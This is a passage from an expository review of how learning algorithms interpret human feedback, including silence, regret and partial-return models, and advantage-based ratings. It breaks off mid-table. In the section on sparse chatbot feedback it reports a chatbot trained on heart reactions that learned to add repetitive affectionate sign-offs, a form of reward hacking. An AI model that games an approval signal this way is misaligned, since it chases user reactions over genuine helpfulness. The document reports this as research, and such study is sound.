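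Of 227 sessions, 125 were reward-focused, 93 balanced, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive, meaning the person rarely responded to anything. The sessions came from 105 volunteers, many of whom trained more than one dog.

The high share of reward-focused sessions partly reflects who was recruited. In the first of the two volunteer studies, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. When Loftin and colleagues ran the same task with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, most sessions were balanced, and replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference.

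Peng, Loftin and colleagues, in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, then gave 30 Mechanical Turk workers a longer task, in which a virtual dog had to carry out commands such as moving a blue chair to the purple room. Here people were mostly silent:

| Task and evaluators | Balanced | Reward-focused | Punishment-focused | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing rats, volunteers | 93 | 125 | 6 | 3 |
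| Chasing rats, paid workers | 446 | 59 | 4 | 10 |
| Household commands, paid workers | 5 | 11 | 42 | 249 |

Peng and colleagues think the workers said little because the dog often did the right thing without being told. The dog still learned the correct behaviour in 90% of the tasks. But a learner whose assumption about silence came from the rat-chasing volunteers would have been wrong about almost everyone in the household task.

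Habits also sometimes change during training. In the first volunteer study, volunteers kept the same habit in both halves of about 85% of sessions, and the most common change was from reward-focused to balanced. One volunteer described letting mistakes pass while the dog was new to the task and punishing them once it had learned, so silence after a mistake was common early on and rare later. SABL cannot represent this change because it assumes that $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ stay fixed.

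The rat task has a known right answer, so Loftin and colleagues could also measure $\varepsilon$. Among the explicit ratings, the average error rate was 0.085 for the volunteers and 0.034 in one of the Mechanical Turk studies. Some volunteers said they had pressed the wrong button or pressed too late. Anyone can see where the rat is in this task, and an evaluator who is unsure of the right answer would presumably make more errors.

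### Learning the habit and the policy together

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two learners that scored praise as +1 and punishment as −1 and took the action with the highest average. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as zero. SABL learned the correct response to all twelve rat positions in 53% of sessions, while the numeric learners did so in 17% and 19%.

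This result supports treating ratings as messages, but it does not show that reading silence helps, because SABL assumed a balanced evaluator in this study and so ignored silence too. Loops of praise cannot explain the gap either, because the dog's move did not affect where the next rat appeared. The gap may exist because SABL used only the last rating of each episode, so people could correct a slip, whereas the numeric learners added up every rating. The comparison did not test that difference separately.

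The second volunteer study tested the use of silence. Its participants had more dog-training experience and were mostly reward-focused. SABL, which still assumed a balanced evaluator, reached full correctness in only 23% of sessions. *Inferring SABL* (I-SABL), which infers the evaluator's feedback habit during training, reached it in 50%.

I-SABL relies on the fact that praise and punishment mean the same thing under every habit. Once they have shown the dog the right answer for a few rat positions, it can look back and see whether the evaluator was silent mostly after its correct moves there or mostly after its mistakes. It can then use that pattern to interpret silence at the other positions. The algorithm does this by *expectation maximisation*, a standard method that alternates between estimating a hidden quantity and improving the main estimate:

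1. Start with a guess at the target policy.
2. Assuming the guess is right, work out how well each pair of values for $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ explains all the responses so far.
3. Use those pairs, weighted by how well they fit, to decide how much silence should count for or against an action.
4. For each situation, choose the action with the highest score. Repeat from step 2 until the policy stops changing.

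Apart from a constant factor, the score in step 4 is

$$\text{score}(a) = w\,(n_a^+ - n_a^-) + w_0\,n_a^0.$$

Here $n_a^+$, $n_a^-$ and $n_a^0$ count the times that praise, punishment and silence followed action $a$ in that situation. The weight $w = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ is fixed, and equals 2.2 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The weight of silence, $w_0$, is the weighted average from step 3 of

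$$\ln\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-}{\varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-}.$$

This is −1.5 for the reward-focused evaluator in the earlier table, +1.5 for the punishment-focused one, and zero for the balanced one. SABL with a known habit uses the same formula, except that the programmer supplies $w_0$.

I-SABL needs some explicit ratings before it can interpret silence, so it should help most late in training, and it did. The two algorithms took about equally long to get half and then three quarters of the rat positions right, and I-SABL was significantly faster only at getting all twelve right. If an evaluator never said anything, I-SABL could not learn either her habit or her policy.

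Only 26 people in the study completed at least one session, but the comparison is a fair test of reading silence because both algorithms treat explicit ratings the same way.

### From single actions to goals

A dog that has separately learned what to do for each of twelve rat positions has learned nothing about what to do for a thirteenth. In a large task, nobody can rate every action in every state, so *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* restricts the target policies to those that would be optimal for some goal.

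The test used a simulated evaluator and a grid of 15 by 15 tiles. Each possible goal combined one of 48 destinations with one of four rules about obstacles: avoid one type, avoid another type, avoid both or avoid neither. That makes 48 × 4 = 192 possible goals. The learner computed the optimal policy for each goal in advance. After every step, it checked whether the step was correct under each policy and applied the same three equations as before.

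A single response is evidence about the correct action on every tile, because praise for a step east raises the probability of every goal for which east was a correct move from that tile and lowers the rest. Once the learner has identified the goal, it can also choose correct actions on tiles it has never visited. Peng and colleagues compare this to a dog that has learned to fetch the newspaper wherever its owner is in the house. Unlike a learner trained by TAMER, this one could plan a detour around a fence if it had the fence's location.

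The researchers ran SABL with each of three assumed habits, and I-SABL with none, against simulated evaluators of each kind. The table gives the average number of steps before the learner ranked the right policy first:

| Simulated evaluator | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | usually failed |
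| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | usually failed | 51 |

When SABL assumed the opposite habit, it did not find the right policy in most runs. Assuming a balanced evaluator was safer. If the evaluator was not balanced, this assumption more than doubled the number of steps, but the learner ignored her silences rather than misreading them. I-SABL did nearly as well as an algorithm that knew a reward-focused evaluator's habit in advance. The gap was somewhat larger for a punishment-focused evaluator.

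I-SABL also needed fewer explicit ratings from the punishment-focused evaluator, about 15 on average compared with 54 from the reward-focused one. As the learner improves, a punishment-focused evaluator has fewer mistakes to punish, and the learner can interpret her silence as a sign that its actions are correct.

These simulated evaluators followed SABL's own equations, with an error rate that was given to the learner. The table therefore shows how much a wrong assumption about silence hurts learning when the rest of the rating rule is right. The method also needs a list of candidate goals short enough to plan for each one separately, and most real tasks do not come with such a list.

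### Telling people what their silence will mean

A designer could tell the evaluator how the learner will interpret silence, rather than infer her habit. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tried this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* with 26 volunteers, who watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The volunteers were silent about 30% of the time.

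At first, the volunteers had no instructions about silence. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Each group rated mirror images of the videos it had already seen, so that people judged the same moves again without recognising them. A learner that used the *Policy Shaping* formula then played 1,000 games with each set of ratings. Its average scores on the two game boards were:

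| Source of ratings | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence meant good made their ratings less useful. But the researchers also told that group to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, and told the other group to press it only for a serious mistake. So the experiment cannot separate the effect of silence from the effect of a stricter standard.

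Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the learner interpreted silence. Treating it as approval worked better than treating it as disapproval, even with ratings from people who had been told that silence meant an action was bad. Zhang and colleagues summarise the study as showing that a learner has to adjust its interpretation to the instructions raters receive, but these results suggest otherwise.

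The videos may explain this, because the researchers had played the recorded games themselves and their moves were better than random. If nine out of ten moves in a video are good, the odds that a given move is good start at 9 to 1. Silence that counts 4.6 to 1 against the move still leaves odds of about 2 to 1 in its favour. The *Policy Shaping* formula starts every action at even odds, so reading silence as approval may have helped by correcting a prior that was too low. Cederborg and colleagues checked this by marking every move in the videos as good, and then every move as bad. Marking them all good worked significantly better, so the results are weak evidence of what the volunteers meant by silence.

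The study also showed a problem with assuming that each state has one correct action. A program that rated the same videos against a single winning strategy scored 444 and 372, less than the volunteers without special instructions. It had marked some moves as bad because they belonged to a different winning strategy, whereas people could approve of several strategies. The goal-based version of SABL avoids this problem because Peng and colleagues count any action that is optimal for the goal as correct.

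### When almost every response is silence

Chatbot users rate very few of the replies they receive. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart emoji to a reply, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the chatbot partly on these hearts. They labelled a reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, and trained a model to predict the probability of a heart.

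The model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts. But it sometimes scored the chatbot lower for correctly refusing a request, because users seldom give a heart to a refusal. Training that gave the model's scores the most weight increased hearts by 28%. Han and colleagues also found that too much weight on hearts could lead the chatbot to add repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", since people often use a heart to end a conversation warmly.

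In SABL's terms, $\mu^+$ depends on the kind of reply. It is close to 1 for a correct refusal and lower for a friendly goodbye. SABL and I-SABL use a single value of $\mu^+$ for every situation, so they would make a similar mistake. Han and colleagues did not try to model these differences and relied on separate measures of safety and helpfulness to constrain the chatbot's behaviour.

Another option is to look at the user's next message. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) has a language model classify that message as positive or negative feedback. The model's instructions give simply moving on to the next stage as an example of positive feedback, but they also tell it to lean towards negative if the message sounds neutral. These instructions are a rating rule written in ordinary language, and how the rule treats a user who says nothing about the previous reply depends on which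 instruction the model follows.

### Praise for corridor B

At the fork, corridor A is correct if the evaluator wants the robot in the kitchen, and C is correct if she wants it in the laboratory. Suppose the robot takes A and the evaluator says nothing. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the probability it assigns to the kitchen being the goal falls from 0.5 to 0.18 if she is reward-focused, but rises to 0.82 if she is punishment-focused.

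But the robot took B, which is wrong for both rooms. Her "good" therefore has the same probability, $\varepsilon(1-\mu^+)$, whichever room she has in mind, so the robot's belief stays at 0.5, as it would have after punishment or silence.

The rule does more harm if the robot considers a third goal. Suppose there is also a storeroom, B is the quickest way to it, and the robot at first considers the three rooms equally likely. For an evaluator with $\mu^+ = 0.1$, praise for B has probability 0.81 if she wants the storeroom and 0.09 if she wants either of the other rooms. One "good" raises the robot's belief in the storeroom to 0.82, and a second raises it to 0.98. If she wanted the kitchen and was praising B because it was quicker than the robot's usual route through C, the robot is now almost certain of the wrong goal.

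Loftin and colleagues state that under their rule one action can be more *likely* to be correct than another, but not more correct. They suggest that a stronger "good" could mean the evaluator is more certain, and they doubt that the strength of people's praise reliably reflects how good an action is. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, object that people often praise an action that is only close to the best one, especially when they are unsure what the best one is. In their rating rule, the chance of praise falls gradually as an action gets further from the one the evaluator prefers.

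## Scoring closeness to the best behaviour

An evaluator who follows a rule like that of He and colleagues grades behaviour by how close it is to the best. To interpret her grades, the learner needs a definition of "close", and two reasonable definitions can give opposite grades.

### Close in action and close in value

A learner's behaviour can be close to a good policy because it matches the policy's actions in most states, or because it loses little value, meaning its total regret is small.

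Suppose two drivers take a mountain road with 100 turns. The first drives 99 turns perfectly but goes over a cliff at the other one. The second takes 40 turns too wide, losing a second at each, but gets the cliff turn right. The first driver agrees with the good policy at 99% of the turns, and the second at only 60%. If going over the cliff is as bad as a delay of 10,000 seconds, the first driver has a regret of 10,000 despite agreeing more often, while the second has a regret of 40.

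An evaluator who marks every turn separately can still teach both drivers the correct action at each turn. The definitions matter more when one rating covers the whole drive. A learner that interprets a rating of 99 out of 100 as "lost almost no value" would conclude that going over the cliff is a minor fault. The definitions also matter when a learner can't get every turn right, because it has to decide which mistakes to avoid first.

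Measuring the distance between actions in a single state has the same problem. Steering two degrees off the ideal line makes little difference on a wide road but could be fatal beside a cliff. Passing a fallen rock on the left or right may be equally good, although the two actions are far apart and the one halfway between them is the worst, because it hits the rock.

### The regret model

Knox and colleagues define closeness by value. In their setting, an evaluator watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the one she prefers. Her choice depends on the total regret of each clip, and the probability that she prefers clip $\sigma_1$ to clip $\sigma_2$ is

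$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big),$$

where $\text{logistic}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If the clips have equal regret, she picks either with probability 0.5. If one has 2 units less regret, she picks it with probability 0.88.

The more common assumption is that she compares *partial return*, which is the reward collected within each clip:

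$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Big).$$

These formulas give different predictions for Knox and colleagues' pair of two-step clips, which both have a return of −2. The optimal clip has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, because each of its two moves takes the learner away from the destination and so wastes two steps, the move itself and the one needed to undo it. An evaluator who judges by regret picks the optimal clip with probability 0.98, and one who judges by partial return picks it with probability 0.5.

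If actions have no random effects, a clip's regret simplifies to

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big[\sum_\sigma r + V^*(\text{end})\Big].$$

This version shows that partial return leaves out how good the learner's position was at the start of the clip and how good it is at the end. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a car driving fast towards a brick wall. One clip ends just before the car crashes, so the car has lost no reward for hitting the wall. In the other, the car starts close to a crash and escapes with a scrape, losing some reward. An evaluator who judges by partial return prefers the first clip, while one who judges by regret prefers the second.

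Regret and partial return also differ when luck affects the outcome. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and has one chance in a million of paying 1,000,000. Buying it loses 1 on average, so the purchase has a regret of 1 whether the ticket wins or loses. The partial return of a winning purchase is 999,998. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and on how the researcher asks. Like partial return, the simplified formula would count the win, because it uses the actual outcome instead of the average one. The negative of this formula is called the *change in expected return*, and it equals negative regret only when outcomes don't depend on chance.

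### From comparing clips to rating one

A rating has no second clip, but the evaluator may compare what she sees with a standard of her own. Suppose she is equally likely to say "good" or "bad" about behaviour with a regret of $c$. Putting $c$ in place of the other clip's regret gives a rating rule:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \sigma) = \text{logistic}\big(c - \text{regret}(\sigma)\big).$$

A larger $c$ means a more lenient evaluator. With $c = 3$, the corridors at the fork earn "good" with these probabilities:

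| Corridor | Regret if she wants the kitchen | Probability of "good" | Regret if she wants the laboratory | Probability of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.27 |
| B | 2 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.73 |
| C | 4 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.95 |

The robot took B, which she rates "good" with probability 0.73 whichever room she wants, so its belief that she wants the kitchen stays at 0.5. If it had taken A, a "good" would have raised that belief to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.27) = 0.78, and a "bad" would have lowered it to 0.06. Criticism from a lenient evaluator is stronger evidence than her praise. With a stricter standard of $c = 1$, praise for A would raise the belief to 0.94 and criticism would lower it only to 0.22.

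This rule is also less likely than the right-or-wrong rule to make the robot confident of a wrong goal. Suppose the robot again considers a storeroom that B reaches fastest, and starts with equal belief in all three rooms. Under the right-or-wrong rule, two "good" ratings for B raised its belief in the storeroom to 0.98. Under the closeness rule with $c = 3$, the same ratings raise it only to 0.46, because an evaluator who wanted either of the other rooms would often praise B too.

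At this fork, a rule based on return with its border at −5 gives the same probabilities, because the best route takes two steps to either room. The two rules give different probabilities when one goal is harder to reach than the other. Suppose the laboratory were ten steps further away through every corridor. An evaluator who wanted it and judged by regret would still praise B with probability 0.73, since B would be only two steps worse than the best route. But a learner that assumed she judged by return would assign almost no probability to praise for a 14-step route, so her praise would make it nearly certain that she wanted the kitchen.

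*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes work by Gong and Zhang in which a person's rating depends on how far behaviour departs from what that person believes to be optimal.

### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Suppose an evaluator compared every possible pair of clips as many times as the learner liked. Knox and colleagues call a model of her choices *identifiable* if any reward function that best fits this data has the same optimal policies as her true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable:

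1. Her choices put all the clips in order, from least regret to most.
2. Regret is never below zero, and it is zero only if every action in the clip is optimal. The clips at the top of the order are therefore exactly those made up of optimal actions.
3. These clips show the learner which actions are optimal in each state.
4. A reward function that fits the data perfectly must put the same clips at the top, so it has the same optimal policies.

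They also prove that partial return can fail this test in three situations. One is when the evaluator never makes a random error. Suppose a learner can play safe and get 0, or gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the learner should take it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the learner should refuse. In both cases, an evaluator who judges by return ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so the learner can't tell from her choices whether to gamble. An evaluator who judges by regret prefers both gambling clips to the safe one if the prize is 11, and the safe one to both if it is 9.

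Partial return can also fail when the learner's actions affect how long an attempt lasts. Suppose every step towards a destination has a reward of −1. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step's reward 1, so the learner should now avoid the destination for as long as it can. But both clips in a pair have the same length, so their totals rise by the same amount and the evaluator's choices between them don't change.

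The remaining failure occurs when clips are only one step long. The discount factor applies only to later rewards, so an algorithm can't infer it from choices between these clips, even though it can change which policy is best.

These proofs are about comparisons, but the argument for regret also works for the rating rule if ratings are noisy. Optimal clips then earn "good" most often, whatever the value of $c$. The argument fails without noise. An evaluator with $c = 3$ who wanted the kitchen would always call A and B "good" and C "bad", so you could never tell from her ratings that A is better than B.

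With limited data, the advantage of regret is smaller. Knox and colleagues generated 100 grid worlds and fitted each model to comparisons from simulated evaluators who judged according to that model. With 30 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour in 83 worlds, compared with 73 for the partial return model.

### Which clips people prefer

To find out how people actually choose, Knox and colleagues taught participants a game in which a delivery van drives around a grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, hitting a sheep costs 50, and each move costs 1 or 2 for fuel. The van can also collect coins and must avoid roadblocks. Participants learned these values first, so the researchers knew the goal behind their choices. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips.

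The final data contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The researchers measured each model's fit by its average loss, where lower is better. The loss can be converted into the probability that the model typically gave to the choice a person made, using a geometric average:

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 0.54 |
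| Regret | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Return, start value and end value with fitted weights | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Regret fits better than partial return, but neither model predicts individual choices well. The test was hard because the researchers deliberately included many pairs for which the models' predictions differ and designed the game to make the best route difficult to see.

The fitted weights suggest that the regret model overstates how much people consider the van's starting position. People gave the value of that position only about half the weight the model predicts. They gave the value of the final position almost as much weight as the reward within the clip, as the model predicts. If people rate single clips in the same way, a learner that starts in a good position will tend to get better ratings than its decisions deserve.

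The researchers recruited 143 people, then excluded 58 for failing a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring at least one clip in which the van hit a sheep. This was a sensible way to remove careless answers, but the people who remained were probably better than average at recognising good driving, an ability the regret model requires.

With sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, learning with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than learning with the partial return model. With sets of about 180 or more, both models always did. But partial return did this well only because the researchers had collected extra comparisons to help it, such as pairs in which one clip reached the end of an attempt and the other did not. Without these comparisons, it led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

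Other researchers have used these results to build simulated evaluators. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) generates its artificial preferences from regret on the grounds that partial return doesn't match human judgements.

### Mistaking closeness for reward

Many algorithms that assume partial return have nevertheless worked well with human judgements. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. These algorithms find a score for each action so that the sums over whole clips predict people's choices, and then treat the scores as rewards. If people judge by regret, the scores that fit are actually advantages relative to the best policy, which are regrets with a minus sign. At the fork, with the kitchen as the goal, these scores are 0 for A, −2 for B and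 −4 for C, whereas the true reward for the first step is the same in every corridor.

If the algorithm estimates the scores exactly, the mistake doesn't change the best policies. In every state, the best action scores 0 and every worse action scores less. A learner that adds up the scores can therefore never get a total above 0, and it gets 0 only by choosing an optimal action at every step. The discount factor makes no difference, because the best possible future total is always 0. Learning can even be faster than with the true reward, because each score already includes the action's long-term consequences.

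The loop that trapped the reward-maximising dog can't form here either. An exact advantage is 0 for a correct move and negative for a wrong one, so no loop has a positive total.

When the scores are estimated, a learner can again get stuck in loops. If all the clips have the same length, adding a constant to every score changes none of the predicted choices, so the data doesn't determine the overall level. Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and a learner paces back and forth on a path. The step forward has an advantage of 0 and the step back has an advantage of −2, so a round trip totals −2. If the estimates are 1.5 too high, the steps score +1.5 and −0.5. Each round trip then totals +1, and a learner that adds up scores never finishes. If the estimates are too low, the learner may instead end the attempt as soon as possible, even when the task is to keep going.

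Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. They compared a learner that treated the scores as rewards and planned ahead with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, Knox and colleagues had correctly predicted which learner would do better, based on whether the best loop had a positive or negative total. In the other two, both learners were near-optimal. Mistaking the scores for rewards was therefore usually harmless in these worlds, where simulated evaluators followed the regret model exactly.

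A partial remedy is to include the time after an attempt has ended, when the learner stays where it is and collects nothing. This gives the scores a fixed reference point of zero, and in the experiments it moved the best score in each state closer to 0. Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem altogether, because adding a constant doesn't change which action scores highest. But a learner that does this can't plan a detour, and neither can TAMER, which acts in the same way.

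Learning from ratings has the same ambiguity if the learner must also estimate the evaluator's standard. If the learner adds a constant to every step's score and raises the standard by that constant times the clip's length, the predicted ratings don't change.

Knox and colleagues apply their explanation to chatbots. Developers commonly train chatbots by learning a score for single replies from people's comparisons and then choosing replies with high scores, without counting the scores of later replies. Leaving out later replies is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but makes sense if it is an advantage, which already takes them into account. Treating the score as an advantage is a more coherent reading of the procedure, but it isn't evidence that people judge replies by regret. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds regret into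 the training objective, on the view that people compare a reply with better ones they can imagine.

Both assumptions remain in use. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes partial return and regret as the two mainstream models, and uses a regret-based method that learns a policy without first learning a reward function.

### Training people to fit the model

Designers can also keep the algorithm and try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. They wanted people to keep the same goal but apply a particular standard when comparing clips.

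In one experiment, people saw each clip's return or regret next to it but weren't told to use the number. In another, people learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised using it. The researchers then repeated the training but tested people on a different game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth. In the simplest experiment, only the question changed. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

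The last experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. The researchers tried to steer people towards using either regret or the change in expected return, which includes the effects of luck.

| Change | Intended standard | People (changed / control) | Judgements moved towards it | Learner performed better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
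| Displaying the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Return | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |
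| New question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the quantity worked, but it isn't practical, because calculating a clip's regret requires the reward function, and a designer who had that function would not need to ask people. The result still shows that people can apply either standard when they have the numbers.

Training people to judge the way an algorithm assumes is practical, but it had mixed results. People trained to judge by partial return did so, but the algorithm performed poorly when it learned from their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return. So getting people to match an algorithm's assumption doesn't help much if the assumption makes their answers uninformative.

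Training in regret didn't carry over to the spaceship game. The researchers suspect that people were tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a new game, and these participants did report more trouble concentrating than those trained in return. There was also less room for improvement, because the untrained control group already fitted the regret model better than the return-trained group fitted the return model. People seem to roughly judge regret without instruction, even though they find it hard to calculate.

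The effects of wording were small and hard to control. In the game with tunnels, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider the change in expected return. Instead, it moved their judgements significantly towards regret.

Most of these groups had only nine or ten people, and each trained person made 50 choices. The statistical tests compared individual choices, so a few unusual participants could have influenced a result. The researchers judged the last column of the table by looking at performance curves, without a statistical test. In the spaceship game, regret training appeared to help the learner without moving people's judgements towards regret, which is a reason to treat that column with caution.

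### Judging without knowing the best behaviour

To score closeness to the best behaviour, an evaluator seems to need to know what that behaviour is. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, and that this assumption holds less well where people lack expertise. Someone who doesn't understand chess may call a good sacrifice a blunder. A learner that assumes she judges by true regret would then look for a goal under which the sacrifice was a mistake, such as keeping as many pieces as possible.

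In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, an evaluator wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure on the right, but wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge reappears on the right. She therefore prefers a clip in which it moves left. The learning algorithm correctly models the edge as a wall and assumes that she also believes it is one, so it infers that she values something at the left edge. The robot may then keep pushing against the wall.

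They propose a model in which she judges a clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

$$\sum_\sigma r + V(\text{end}).$$

Here $V$ is her own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The learner estimates $r$ and $V$ separately, so it can attribute her mistake about the wall to $V$ without distorting the goal in $r$. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under certain conditions, including that she always imagines the future unfolding in the same way.

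In a simulation on a 25-tile grid, two evaluators had the same goal but only one believed in the shortcut. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips, a lot for so small a grid, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips ended on the same tile, because $V$ then cancelled out. This wouldn't help with ratings, because each rating covers a single clip and there is no second $V$ to cancel the first. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that their model could be adapted to ratings but did not test this.

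Their model also works only if people judge the way it describes. If people judge by regret and have false beliefs about their surroundings, it can recover the wrong goal. *SP3O* (2026) offers another compromise between partial return and regret, meant to require less knowledge from evaluators than regret does.

The objection matters less in tasks where people can see whether the learner is making progress. Participants in the delivery game often couldn't have worked out the best route, yet regret still described their choices better than return did. The objection is most serious when the learner is supposed to outperform the evaluator. Marklund and Van Roy point out that people build AI systems partly to make good decisions in situations where people can't.

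Even an expert evaluator must choose whose best behaviour to use as the standard. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, compare a short road along a cliff, which is better for a car that never slips, with a longer, safer road, which is better for a car that sometimes does. They suggest that people judge an action by its advantage under the policy they expect the learner to follow after training, which may not be the optimal policy.

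To test whether such expectations matter, they showed one group of people a video of a self-driving car handling traffic well, a second group a video of it crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. The final analysis had 46 people in each group and used only the answers participants were extremely confident about. People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

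Dandekar and colleagues also simulated a learner that sometimes moved at random on a grid with cliffs. When it did so half the time, its average return was −7.4 if trained by an evaluator who knew this, and −8.5 if trained by one who expected no random moves. But when it moved at random only a tenth of the time, the evaluator who expected no random moves did better, with an average return of 3.1 compared with 1.5. Knowing the learner's limits didn't always make an evaluator's judgements more useful.

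These expectations can still mislead a learner about the goal. An evaluator might prefer the long road only because she thinks the car might slip. A learner that assumes she is judging it against a perfect driver has to explain her preference another way, perhaps by inferring that she dislikes the cliff road itself. It might then avoid that road even after it has learned to drive safely, unless her ratings change as she watches it improve.

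## Judging improvement over what the learner did before

An evaluator who changes her ratings as she watches the learner improve gives *policy-dependent ratings*. She may praise an action early in training and criticise the same action later, even though her goal hasn't changed. A rule that marks actions right or wrong, or scores how close they come to the best, can't account for this because it gives an action the same chance of praise throughout training.

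MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people rate an action by how much it improves on what the learner usually does at the moment, and that their ratings behave like the action's advantage over the learner's current policy. Regret also compares an action with a baseline, but its baseline is the best policy, which stays the same as the learner changes.

### What the advantage predicts

Suppose the evaluator wants the robot in the kitchen, and the robot takes corridor A with probability $p$ and C the rest of the time. The value of the fork is $-2p - 6(1-p) = 4p - 6$. Subtracting this from the value of each corridor gives the ratings she should give:

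| How often the robot takes A | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | +4 | +2 | 0 |
| 25% | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| 50% | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| 75% | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| Always | 0 | −2 | −4 |

Praise for A decreases as the learner takes A more often. This happens in any task, because the value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the learner takes each action. As the probability of one action approaches 1, the average approaches that action's value, so its advantage approaches zero. MacGlashan and colleagues call this *diminishing returns*. The evaluator has less work to do and never has to announce that training is over.

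Larger improvements get larger ratings, a pattern called *differential feedback*. When the robot always takes C, switching to A saves four steps and switching to B saves two, so A gets twice as much praise. The learner can therefore tell which changes matter most.

B earns praise until the robot takes A half the time, and criticism after that. This lets an evaluator guide a learner that never does the right thing on its own, because she can praise whatever comes closer to it. MacGlashan and colleagues call the pattern "policy shaping", also the name of the unrelated algorithm by Griffith and colleagues.

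Professional animal trainers learn to use all three techniques, so the advantage is a reasonable guess at how skilled teachers rate. This doesn't show that untrained people rate the same way.

An evaluator who followed the rule exactly would also give as much criticism as praise, because the ratings in each row of the table add up to zero when weighted by how often the robot takes each corridor. But nearly all of Knox and Stone's TAMER trainers gave more praise. They may have been comparing the learner with how it behaved some time earlier, so a learner that kept improving would keep earning praise. That doesn't explain the praise for learners that still played badly.

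### A dog with a record

Several earlier studies had found that people give fewer ratings as training goes on. Diminishing returns would explain this, but so would tiredness. A change from praise to criticism for the same step is harder to explain by tiredness, so MacGlashan and colleagues looked for such a change.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green tiles. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Participants saw examples of all three behaviours and learned which kind of dog they had. They then rated every step on a slider from −50 (punishments including a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats), with zero meaning "do nothing".

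Each dog made three walks and followed a script, whatever ratings it got. The first two walks were bad, middling or good, depending on the group. The third was middling for everyone. The researchers compared the ratings of its first step:

| Dog's first two walks | Sign of the advantage | Mean rating | Median rating |
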